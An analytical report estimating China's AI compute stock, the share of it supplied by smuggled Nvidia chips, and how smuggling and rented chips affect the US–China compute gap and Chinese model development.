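The smuggled share depends as much on the estimate of China's total AI compute as on the estimate of smuggled chips, so an independent check on the total would be useful. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate of 2.8 million H100e is based on the work China's AI systems do rather than on chip counts.

The estimate starts with inference. ChinaTalk adds up the compute needed for chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses, and gets 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Business use is the largest single item, at 50,000. To get that figure, ChinaTalk starts from OpenAI's disclosures about its biggest customers, adds guesses for other American companies and assumes that Chinese businesses use about 40 percent as much. Recommendation systems, surveillance, military and industrial uses account for another 75,000, but there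 is little public evidence for these. About 300 million casual chatbot users need only about 1,000 H100e in total.

For training, ChinaTalk starts from the 2.788 million H800-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and adds 50% for suspected underreporting. It then estimates how many runs and experiments other Chinese developers carry out. The total is 298 million H100e-hours a year, about 71 times the adjusted figure for V3.

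ChinaTalk converts this work into a number of chips in three steps:

inference chips = 237,000 ÷ 55% = 431,000

training chips = 298,000,000 ÷ 2,336 hours a year = 128,000

total stock = (431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 20% = about 2.8 million

The 55 percent is ChinaTalk's estimate of how busy inference chips are. The 2,336 hours are based on the assumption that training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent utilisation. The last step allows for chips that are in transit, waiting for installation or held in reserve. Using 10 percent instead of 20 percent raises the total to 5.6 million, and using 30 percent lowers it to 1.9 million.

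The last step seems to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20 percent as the share of all chips working at a given moment. But the 431,000 and 128,000 already include idle chips, because the first two steps allow for them. At a given moment, 237,000 chips are working on inference and an average of 34,000 on training. Dividing their sum by 20 percent gives a total stock of about 1.36 million H100e, less than half of ChinaTalk's figure.

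The 20 percent could instead mean the share of chips in service, whether busy or idle. The 2.8 million figure would then be right, but about 2.2 million H100e would be out of service. That is hard to believe, because Chinese companies pay large premiums for smuggled chips and rent another million H100e that they would have little reason to leave unused. More likely, China's AI systems do more work than ChinaTalk estimates, or the stock is smaller.

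ChinaTalk's scenarios for 2026 raise the same doubt. If demand for inference grows fivefold and the utilisation rates stay the same, China will need about 11 million H100e by the end of the year. Domestic production, legal imports and smuggling would add only about 1.5 million in 2026, even if smuggling continues at its 2025 rate. Fivefold growth would require far more renting, much more efficient software or much higher utilisation.

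The close match between ChinaTalk's two totals is therefore weak evidence that either is correct. If 452,000 smuggled H100e are part of a total of 1.36 million, the accessible share is 33 percent instead of 16, and if the total is 5.6 million, it is 8 percent.

### Official Chinese figures

China had 1,590,000 petaflops of AI compute (1.59 × 10^21 operations a second) at the end of 2025, according to a speech on the website of its National Data Administration. A reader cited the speech in a comment on ChinaTalk's supply-side article.

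The quoted figure doesn't specify how many bits the numbers in those operations have. We need to know this to convert the figure to H100e, because an H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. The next table also converts 1,882 exaflops, another figure quoted as official.

| Official figure | If it means 16-bit operations | If it means 8-bit operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,590 exaflops | 1.61 million H100e | 0.80 million H100e |
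| 1,882 exaflops | 1.90 million H100e | 0.95 million H100e |

The 16-bit reading is more plausible. At 8 bits, the official end-2025 figure would be lower than ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese-made chips alone, even before counting legal imports or smuggled chips. At 16 bits, it is about 11 percent below ChinaTalk's in-country total and 14 percent below Epoch AI's, which is fairly close. Unlike the demand-side estimate, the official figure comes from outside both organisations.

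It is unclear whether the official total includes smuggled chips. If officials add up the capacity that data centres report, the total could easily include smuggled servers, because selling them inside China is legal and an operator can report its exaflops without saying where the chips came from. But owners who fear American sanctions may not report smuggled servers, and officials may miss private clusters. The total may also include weaker Nvidia cards that ChinaTalk doesn't count.

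At 16-bit precision, the official figure is about 240,000 H100e higher than ChinaTalk's total for legal and domestic chips. The uncertainty about domestic production alone is more than twice this difference, so the difference is not a reliable estimate of smuggling. If the official figure includes all smuggled chips, they make up 28 percent of it by ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling and 41 percent by Epoch AI's. If it includes none, adding them gives shares of 22 and 29 percent.

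## What smuggling does to the US–China compute gap

At the end of 2025, the United States had about eight times as much AI compute as China. Without China's smuggled chips, the ratio would have been about twelve to one. Both ratios use Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents (H100e). That is about a third of the compute in China but about 3 percent of the world's.

The two fractions differ because China's stock is a small part of the world's. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of all AI compute, so the world total is about 20 million. China's 1.86 million is about 9 percent of that, and smuggled chips, at 35 percent of China's stock, are about 3 percent of the world total.

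Smuggling moves chips but doesn't add to the world total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that total mainly from chipmakers' revenue, so a B200 counts once whether it ends up in Texas or Shenzhen. The total could easily be off by a million. An error in Oracle's figures had inflated it by about that much until April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026). If the total were 19 million or 21 million, smuggled chips would still make up between 3.1 and 3.5 percent of it.

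### Does China have 5 percent or 10?

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In October it estimated that about 10 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 had ended up in China, and 72 percent in the United States.

The difference between owning chips and hosting them explains little. Epoch AI thinks most chips that Chinese companies own are in China, and neither figure includes chips they rent abroad.

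Smuggled chips explain much more of the difference between the April and October figures. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the April figure counts Nvidia's official sales to China and all of Huawei's Ascend chips, so it leaves out smuggled chips, such as a B200 that a Malaysian company bought and sent on to Shanghai. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data on 30 April. The October figure comes from customs records and Chinese production data. Juniewicz's Malaysian figures suggest that Chinese customs records can include smuggled servers.

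Adding the missing chips to the April figure nearly doubles it.

| Compute in China, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Official Nvidia and AMD sales, and Huawei | about 1,000,000 | just over 5% |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 3.3% |
| Other Chinese chipmakers | 200,000 | 1.0% |
| **Total** | about 1,860,000 | 9.3% |

This explanation is incomplete because it ignores the dates. The October data run to at least the middle of 2026, since 何 reports that the United States received 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of that year. By then, the world's stock had probably grown to about 32 million H100e. China had gained about 400,000 H100e from its own chipmakers and perhaps 120,000 to 240,000 from smugglers, which would put its share at about 8 percent. Without any smuggled chips, its share would be about 5 percent.

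The published 10 percent is therefore easier to explain if the customs data include smuggled chips. The remaining two points could come from rounding, from weaker Nvidia cards that the sales data leave out, or from more smuggling than Epoch AI's median estimate. Because either of the first two could explain the difference, it isn't good evidence of more smuggling.

### The gap with and without smuggling

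A fair comparison needs both countries' stocks at the same date. Applying the 72 percent share to the world's 20 million H100e gives the United States 14.4 million at the end of 2025. The true figure may be as low as 13.7 million if the high US share in early 2026 pulled up the average, or as high as 15 million if Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 75 percent was right. Either would change the ratios below by about 5 percent.

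The table keeps China's legal and domestic chips at 1.2 million H100e and varies only the smuggled chips. The last two columns also count rented compute on China's side, using ChinaTalk's median of 1,026,000 H100e.

| Smuggled compute (H100e) | US to China, by location | Rented chips added to China | Rented chips also taken from the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| 290,000 (low end) | 9.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
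| 660,000 (median) | 7.7 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 1,600,000 (high end) | 5.1 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

The third column is closer to the truth than the fourth, because most of the large known rentals are in Southeast Asia. Counting a chip in Johor as part of China's compute does not reduce the compute located in the United States. The fourth column would be right if all the rented chips were in American data centres.

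Renting narrows the gap more than smuggling does. With both, the ratio of US to Chinese compute is 5.0. Ending smuggling alone would raise it to 6.5, and ending renting alone would raise it to 7.7.

The calculation without smuggling assumes that the smuggled chips would have gone to neither country. If American companies had bought all 660,000 H100e instead, the US total would be about 15.1 million, or about 12.5 times China's. That is only slightly more than 12 times because 660,000 H100e, though a lot for China, is less than 5 percent of what the United States has.

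ChinaTalk's lower estimate of smuggling makes the effect smaller. On its figures, smuggled chips narrow the in-country gap from 10.6 to 7.9.

Spending gives a rough check on these ratios. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says Chinese companies reportedly spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and estimates that sanctions make compute about 60 percent more expensive for them. If American companies paid the lower price, they bought about 6.4 times as much compute. The chip estimates give a similar ratio for 2025, about 7, if the United States received 70 percent of the 12 million H100e added worldwide. Without smuggled chips, it would be 11. The check is only rough because reported spending may include chips that Chinese companies installed abroad.

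Smuggling hardly changes the gap in absolute terms. The US lead over China was 12.5 million H100e, and would have been 13.2 million without smuggling. Epoch AI compares the smuggled total to what xAI, a single American AI company, had at the time. Before making its own smuggling estimate, Epoch AI also judged that smuggling was unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to significantly close the gap with the largest American cloud companies.

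The ratio matters more for policies that set a relative limit. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10 percent of America's, according to ChinaTalk. By the figures above, China had 8 percent without smuggled chips and 13 percent with them, so a regulator who counted only official sales and Chinese production would have thought China was under the proposed cap. Moolenaar's later bill, the SCALE Act, drops the cap and would allow exports of chips up to 10 percent more powerful than the best China can make at scale.

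### How fast smuggling would have to grow

The gap is widening because the United States is adding compute much faster than China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. It expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent as many. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does roughly a seventh as much arithmetic. Even using Epoch AI's high estimate for Huawei and low estimate for Nvidia, Huawei's output would be only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

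Google's chips add to the American lead. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which produces them, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. That is more than all the AI compute in China at the end of 2025.

If the world adds 30 million H100e in 2026, 2.5 times the roughly 12 million it added in 2025, and the United States keeps getting 78 percent of additions, the United States will have about 37.8 million at the end of 2026. China will have about 2.25 million in legal and domestic chips. If smugglers bring in another 480,000, as they did in 2025, the US lead will widen from 7.7 times China's compute to about 11 times. If they bring in half as much, it will widen to 12 times.

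How much smuggling would have to grow to keep its effect constant depends on how that effect is measured.

| What stays the same | Smuggled in 2026 (H100e) | Compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The gap without smuggling is 1.55 times the gap with it | 580,000 | 1.2 times |
| Smuggling raises China's compute by 4.6 percent of the US total | 1,070,000 | 2.2 times |
| The gap itself stays at 7.7 | 1,970,000 | 4.1 times |

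Smuggling has to grow only a little in the first row because that row compares it only with China's other supplies, which are growing slowly. The second row better measures how much smuggling helps China keep up with the United States. If American additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, smuggling would eventually have to grow as fast to maintain that effect.

Growth may not stay that fast. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since then. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between Nvidia's Blackwell chips and its next generation, Rubin. If world additions only doubled in 2026, the figure in the second row would fall from 2.2 times to about 1.8.

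Smugglers could get most of the required growth from better chips. The chips Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026 average about 3.9 H100e each. If smugglers moved 280,000 of them, as many as in 2025, they would bring in about 1.09 million H100e, enough for the second row. But Nvidia sells many of its newest chips in 72-chip racks, which are hard to smuggle. At $40,000 each, roughly Epoch AI's figure for a B300, 280,000 chips would also cost over $11 billion before any markup.

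Smuggling can't realistically close the gap completely, but smuggled chips could remain a large part of China's supply for years. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers can provide, and will get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia a compute lead of about 100 to 1. If 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year were smuggled into China, it would provide about as much compute as Huawei could produce using only Chinese memory.

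Smuggling memory instead of finished chips would be of limited help to China. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei would still have to put that memory into much weaker chips.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

The amount of compute in one place matters for large training runs, but national totals don't measure it. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. It has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

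Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the data centre's capacity from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. The first building opened in June 2025 with about 19,000 H100e. Two more buildings brought the total to 81,000 by August 2026, using Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. The world's largest data centre had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024, so Horinger was two years behind. It is likely to fall further behind, because the largest data centre's capacity has doubled every seven months since then. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100e in early 2028. Colossus 1, SpaceX's older site, had passed that level by February 2025.

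The ratio between the two sites is about 14 to 1, only slightly wider than the national gap of 11 or 12 to 1 projected for the end of 2026. Horinger is therefore weak evidence that China's compute is unusually scattered, and better evidence that China hasn't made up for its smaller total by concentrating more of it at one site.

The chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would fill about eight sites the size of Horinger, but there is no sign that anyone has put them together. A Chinese company that wants one very large cluster of Nvidia chips would probably find it easier to rent one in a place like Johor than to assemble one from resellers' small batches.

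### More chips and more power

Jensen Huang thinks the gap in chip quality matters much less than American officials believe. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2026, he said that AI is a parallel computing problem and asked why China couldn't "just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together because energy's free". He is partly right. Weaker chips use more electricity for the same work, but that matters less where power is cheap. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with about 1.5 for an H200.

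But China doesn't have four or ten times as many chips. Huawei makes a quarter as many as Nvidia. To match Nvidia's expected output in 2026, Huawei would need to make about 39 million Ascends, 26 times its forecast production. At Horinger's efficiency, those chips would draw about 48 gigawatts. China couldn't supply that many chips even if it could supply the power for free. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger suggests that buildings aren't the main constraint either. It assumes that only about 76 percent of the rack space there is in use, based on a reported rate for the wider area.

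Huang also said that China makes 60 percent of the world's "mainstream" chips. ChinaTalk replies that most of these chips go into cars, appliances and industrial motors and are no use for AI.

ChinaTalk argues that the US and China wouldn't be equal even if they had the same number of H100e. It compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100e each. The first has about 1.55 million mostly powerful chips, and the second has about 7 million mostly weak ones. The second country's chips have slower memory, can't use the newest low-precision arithmetic, and must exchange data more often over slow links. In an eight-chip B200 server, for example, the links between chips move 14.4 terabytes a second in total, compared with 64 for the chips' memory. ChinaTalk concludes that the second country couldn't train the next generation of frontier models.

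China's stock appears to consist of many relatively weak chips. ChinaTalk's tally comes to about 4.8 million chips, averaging 0.38 H100 equivalents (H100e) each. Smuggled chips make up only about 7 percent of the total, but without them the average would fall to 0.31 H100e.

ChinaTalk's conclusion is probably too strong, since it partly depends on assuming that the second country's best chips are scattered across several clusters. Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* argues that Huawei should be judged by its whole systems, in which fast optical links and shared memory can compensate for weaker chips. That could help Huawei's customers get more out of their chips, but better networking can't overcome a 26-fold difference in output.

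Memory speed is a stronger reason to think the gap is smaller than it looks. On ChinaTalk's figures, the United States had only about 3.6 times as much total memory speed as China at the end of 2025, assuming American chips have about as much memory speed per H100e as the H100 and B200. The ratio is this low mainly because China legally bought 1.5 million H20s, so smuggling changes the gap much less for work limited by memory. Without smuggled chips, the ratio would have been 4.2. Both ratios overstate China's position on busy services, where the H20 loses much of its advantage.

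Huawei's chips also compare better on cost when the measure is memory speed. Epoch AI assumes the Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, half the price of a B300. At those prices, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips have the same memory speed per dollar. Supply may still limit buyers, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just 320,000 950DTs in 2026.

A large gap in total compute also doesn't have to mean an equally large gap between the best models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, and argued that America's larger supply of chips would matter more for using AI throughout the economy. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This fits RAND's argument, though lower prices in China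 may account for part of the difference.

Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100e, a small part of the American total. If the Chinese government pooled all the compute in the country at the end of 2025, a single project would have 1.86 million H100e, slightly more than OpenAI. Without the smuggled chips, it would have only 1.2 million. Pooling would be very disruptive because the chips belong to competing companies that already use them to serve customers. Developers also can't easily combine Nvidia and Huawei chips in one training run.

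## What smuggled chips give China's leading AI developers

What smuggled chips add to Chinese models depends on which companies have them, because developers don't share a single pool of chips. Public allegations link smuggled chips to three leading developers: Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The reports give rough chip numbers for Moonshot and DeepSeek, which together amount to only about 1 to 4 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents.

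### Moonshot AI

The most detailed evidence is about Moonshot. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises financing documents that Bloomberg obtained. According to the documents, Moonshot signed a deal in August 2026 to rent 32 Supermicro servers with Nvidia B300 chips in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China. If each server holds the usual eight chips, the deal covers 256 B300s, or about 640 H100e.

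The owner, a drone distributor called Lingmeixin, borrowed 200 million yuan ($30 million) from a Beijing bank to buy the servers, offering the servers and the Moonshot contract as security. Moonshot says the documents are inaccurate, that it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin, and that it did not approve the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. The change could have corrected an error or hidden a real customer. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had a US export licence for the chips.

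Even if the documents are right, these servers did not train Kimi K3, because Moonshot released that model in July. The White House's accusation about K3 came from Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, who said that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Kratsios published no evidence with the quoted statement, which doesn't give the location of the servers Moonshot allegedly acquired. If they are outside China, their chips are not smuggled in the sense used here.

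Rented chips seem to have mattered more for K3 than smuggled ones. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for K3's development. Moonshot was also planning to rent more, but it dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwells in Indonesia the week Washington announced its remote access rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the price Tencent is paying for its chips in Japan, $150 million would rent about 4,700 H100e, seven times what the Qingyang servers provide.

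### DeepSeek and Alibaba

The allegations about DeepSeek involve more chips but are less well documented. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was training its next major model with thousands of smuggled Blackwells. It cited six people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. "Thousands" could mean 2,000 to nearly 10,000 chips, or 5,000 to 25,000 H100e.

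Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no evidence of dealers setting up data centres abroad, passing inspection and then dismantling them, as alleged. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" but said it follows up every tip.

Two months later, a senior Trump administration official made a similar claim. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official said that DeepSeek had used Blackwells for its latest model and probably kept them at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment, Arab News reports. The official's account supports The Information's, but the two may rely on some of the same people.

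The hardware DeepSeek has disclosed using is older and probably legal. It trained its V3 model, the basis for its well-known R1, in 2.788 million H800-hours, or about 57 days on the 2,048 H800s that Tom's Hardware mentions. Such disclosures will rarely reveal smuggling, because a company that trains on banned chips has good reason not to say so. The US official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American hardware from its new model.

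The public evidence on Alibaba is weaker. Grunewald links to a May 2026 Bloomberg report that US officials suspect smugglers of sending Nvidia chips to Alibaba through Thailand. That suspicion doesn't establish what Alibaba received or how it used the chips. Alibaba also rents Nvidia chips legally in Southeast Asia, so its use of Nvidia chips doesn't prove that any were smuggled.

### The other buyers

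Nobody has publicly identified the users of most smuggled chips, and many buyers probably don't train frontier models. Epoch AI cites one dealer who said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time and another who described a single order for 2,000. A Chinese electrical appliance maker ordered about 2,400 chips worth $120 million, an order so large that Nvidia insisted on inspecting the installation. Universities and a state telecoms company also appear in the records described earlier.

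A few hundred H100s are useful for running a model or adapting an existing one, but are far too few to train a leading model from scratch. Small orders can't account for all the smuggled chips, though. The Supermicro case alone involves about 80,000, and few companies outside the large internet and cloud businesses could use a substantial share of them.

The buyer may also not be the user. If the Qingyang documents are right, a drone distributor owns the servers and an AI developer uses them. Many other smuggled chips may belong to little-known companies that rent them out, in which case a list of buyers would understate how much leading developers benefit.

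### How many chips a training run needs

The number of chips needed for a training run depends on its size, its length and how much of the chips' peak speed the developer can use:

H100e needed = operations ÷ (seconds × 1.979 × 10^15 × utilisation)

DeepSeek's V3 gives a realistic figure for utilisation. DeepSeek says that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At peak 8-bit speed, 2.788 million H800-hours would provide 2.0 × 10^25, so DeepSeek used about 17 percent of the peak. A developer who trains with 16-bit numbers can use at most half of the 8-bit speed, and in practice rarely gets more than about 40 percent of that half. The calculations below therefore assume 20 percent utilisation. (This is a different quantity from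 ChinaTalk's 80 percent, which is the share of time that chips in a training cluster are working.)

At that rate, one H100e performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. The largest training run with a known size was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI.

There seems to be no published figure for Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TrendForce's *Kimi K3 Dominates Global Open-Source Models* (2026), but models this large normally use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. The table therefore includes a hypothetical Chinese flagship model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens.

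| Training run | Operations | H100e needed for three months | Compared with 660,000 smuggled H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 0.2% |
| Hypothetical Chinese flagship | 1.8 × 10^25 | 5,800 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 162,000 | 25% |
| Five times Grok 4 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 812,000 | 123% |

The 640 H100e in Qingyang would need more than two years to train the hypothetical flagship. DeepSeek's much larger alleged cluster of 5,000 Blackwells (12,500 H100e) could train a model with about twelve times V3's training compute in three months.

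The smuggled stock is therefore large compared with recent Chinese training runs but not with the runs that American companies can now afford. The last row of the table shows the size of a frontier American run a year after Grok 4 if training compute kept growing at its recent rate. All the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would not be enough for that run, even if one company had them in one place. They are actually scattered among many owners, so they can't all be used for a single run.

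A developer needs compute for more than the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. If a Chinese developer divided its compute the same way, the hypothetical flagship would require about 15,000 H100e running all year, and a model the size of Grok 4 would require about 400,000.

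ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate is that China as a whole has 128,000 H100e dedicated to training. Its estimate of smuggled compute is 3.5 times that. So most smuggled chips are probably used for something other than training, or Chinese companies train more than ChinaTalk thinks.

### Converting compute into months

One way to value smuggled chips is to ask how long a developer would otherwise have to wait for the same compute. Suppose frontier training compute multiplies by g every year. After t years it has grown by a factor of g^t. If smuggling multiplies a developer's usable compute by k, the time gained is the t at which g^t = k:

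time gained in years = ln k ÷ ln g

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. ChinaTalk's figures imply that smuggled chips multiply the compute inside China by about 1.3 (1,816,000 ÷ 1,364,000), while Epoch AI's figures imply a factor of 1.55.

| k | Basis | Months gained if g = 4 | If g = 5 | If g = 6 |
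|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | ChinaTalk, including rented chips | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 | ChinaTalk, in-country | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1.55 | Epoch AI, in-country | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 2.33 | Top of Epoch AI's interval, in-country | 7.3 | 6.3 | 5.7 |

The central estimate is therefore two to three months. It changes little across Epoch AI's interval for g, but training compute can't grow faster than the total stock of chips forever. If growth in training compute slowed to 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate for the world's stock of chips, the gain would rise to about 2.6 months for k = 1.3 and 4.4 months for k = 1.55.

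The formula assumes that every developer gets the same proportional boost, which is certainly wrong. A company with 10,000 H100e of legal chips that adds 5,000 smuggled Blackwells multiplies its compute by 2.25, which is worth six months, while a company that gets no smuggled chips gains nothing directly. National averages could therefore badly understate how much smuggling helped DeepSeek, if the allegations are true.

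It also assumes that a company with less compute would train a proportionally smaller model. But final training runs may use only a tenth of a developer's research compute, so a developer that lost a quarter of its chips could keep its biggest run the same size and cut experiments instead. That would protect the next model but probably weaken the one after it.

Better algorithms reduce the gain from smuggling because they give developers another way to catch up. If compute grew fivefold each year and better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year. The gain would then be only 1.2 months for k = 1.3 and 1.9 months for k = 1.55. The smaller gain assumes that Chinese developers can find or copy the improvements without the extra chips.

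Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has a similar effect, because a developer that can copy some of a rival's capabilities needs less compute to match them. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale to build K3. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Moonshot has moved on to other American models because OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. If American companies stop distillation, smuggled chips will become more valuable.

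### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI measures it with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

More recent measurements disagree, partly because they test different abilities.

| Measurement | Result |
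|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open-weight against closed models since January 2026 | Four months behind on average |
| Discussion of a US government evaluation of DeepSeek, May 2026 | About eight months behind |
| Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, on Kimi K3 | A couple of weeks behind |
| Progress Index, on Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days behind one US model |

The Epoch AI comparison in the first row isn't strictly between China and the United States, because some open-weight models (those anyone can download) come from elsewhere. The eight-month figure comes from the title of an online discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. One commenter thought DeepSeek had tuned its model for public benchmarks and that the model was weaker on unseen tests. The commenter added that a less charitable reader might distrust benchmarks that only the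 US government can run.

Kimi K3 produced the widest disagreement. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it above every American model except Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

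The British and American governments' AI testing institutes found a much larger gap in hacking ability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Fedasiuk's estimate of a couple of weeks may be fair for the work that popular benchmarks cover, but it doesn't describe K3's abilities in general.

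By December, Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Three to eight months seems a reasonable estimate of the lag in late 2026, with the shorter end applying to general benchmarks.

The two to three months that the formula attributes to smuggling look substantial beside the average measured lag of seven months. But the formula overpredicts the lag when applied to the whole compute gap. If the United States has 7.7 times as much compute as China, the formula implies that Chinese models should be 15 months behind. Counting rented chips reduces the ratio to 5.0 and the implied lag to 12 months.

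Chinese developers evidently make up for much of their disadvantage through algorithms, distillation or a greater focus on their best models. If these would also have offset about half the loss of smuggled chips, smuggling is worth one to two months rather than two to three. This adjustment is rough because much of America's compute belongs to companies that don't train frontier models.

### Best chips available, or replaceable ones?

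Smuggled chips may matter more than their share of the total suggests, because they are the best hardware in China. Among chips in the country that are at least as fast as an H100, smuggled ones provide about 80 percent of the compute. ChinaTalk says Chinese training clusters need the country's best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, and that China could have plenty of compute for inference and still struggle to train its next models.

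The Qingyang contract is some evidence of how much developers value such chips. Its rent of 432 million yuan ($64.8 million) comes to about $100,000 per H100e, three times what Tencent is paying in Japan, although the contracts may differ in length. Bloomberg estimates that the price is about 350 percent above the going rate in the United States. Few companies would pay that much if they could easily get a cheaper substitute.

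Developers could most plausibly replace smuggled chips with rented ones, which include the same Blackwells. ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute is larger than either estimate of smuggled compute, and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained leading models abroad. Until November 2026, a well-funded developer that lost access to smuggled chips could probably have rented others in Malaysia or Indonesia within months.

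Domestic chips can replace smuggled ones more easily for inference than for training. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, which is more than Epoch's median estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025. But domestic chips are hard to train on, as DeepSeek found with R2, and Epoch judged in 2025 that the domestic supply was too fragmented and defect-prone for frontier training.

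Developers can still replace smuggled chips indirectly by serving users on domestic Ascends and keeping their Nvidia chips for training. They had plenty of room to do this in 2025, when DeepSeek still served most of its tokens on Western hardware, according to Patel and colleagues. In principle, the legally imported H800s, at 116,000 H100e, would also cover most of ChinaTalk's estimate for training, though they are ageing and spread across several companies.

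Developers' complaints suggest that these substitutes don't meet demand. *A big lesson of my China visit*, published in Understanding AI and based on visits to Moonshot and several other leading companies, concludes that compute shortages were holding Chinese AI back. Insiders cited by Cornelißen say the developer Z.ai has postponed its GLM-5.5 model from November to the end of 2026, and that new US restrictions could delay it into 2027. News coverage now puts the possible lag at up to nine months (e.g. Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

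The insiders forecast that if Moonshot lost all its compute abroad, the time between its flagship models could grow from six months to twelve or more. If each flagship takes about the same amount of compute, a rough estimate would be that Moonshot gets at least half of its compute from chips it rents abroad. Losing the 640 H100e in Qingyang, if Moonshot has them, would matter far less.

Rented chips were therefore probably a good replacement for smuggled ones through most of 2026, at least for the biggest developers. They will be a much worse replacement if the US government refuses most licences under its new rule. Developers such as Moonshot would then have to wait for licensed H200s, train on Ascends or buy smuggled Blackwells from dealers.
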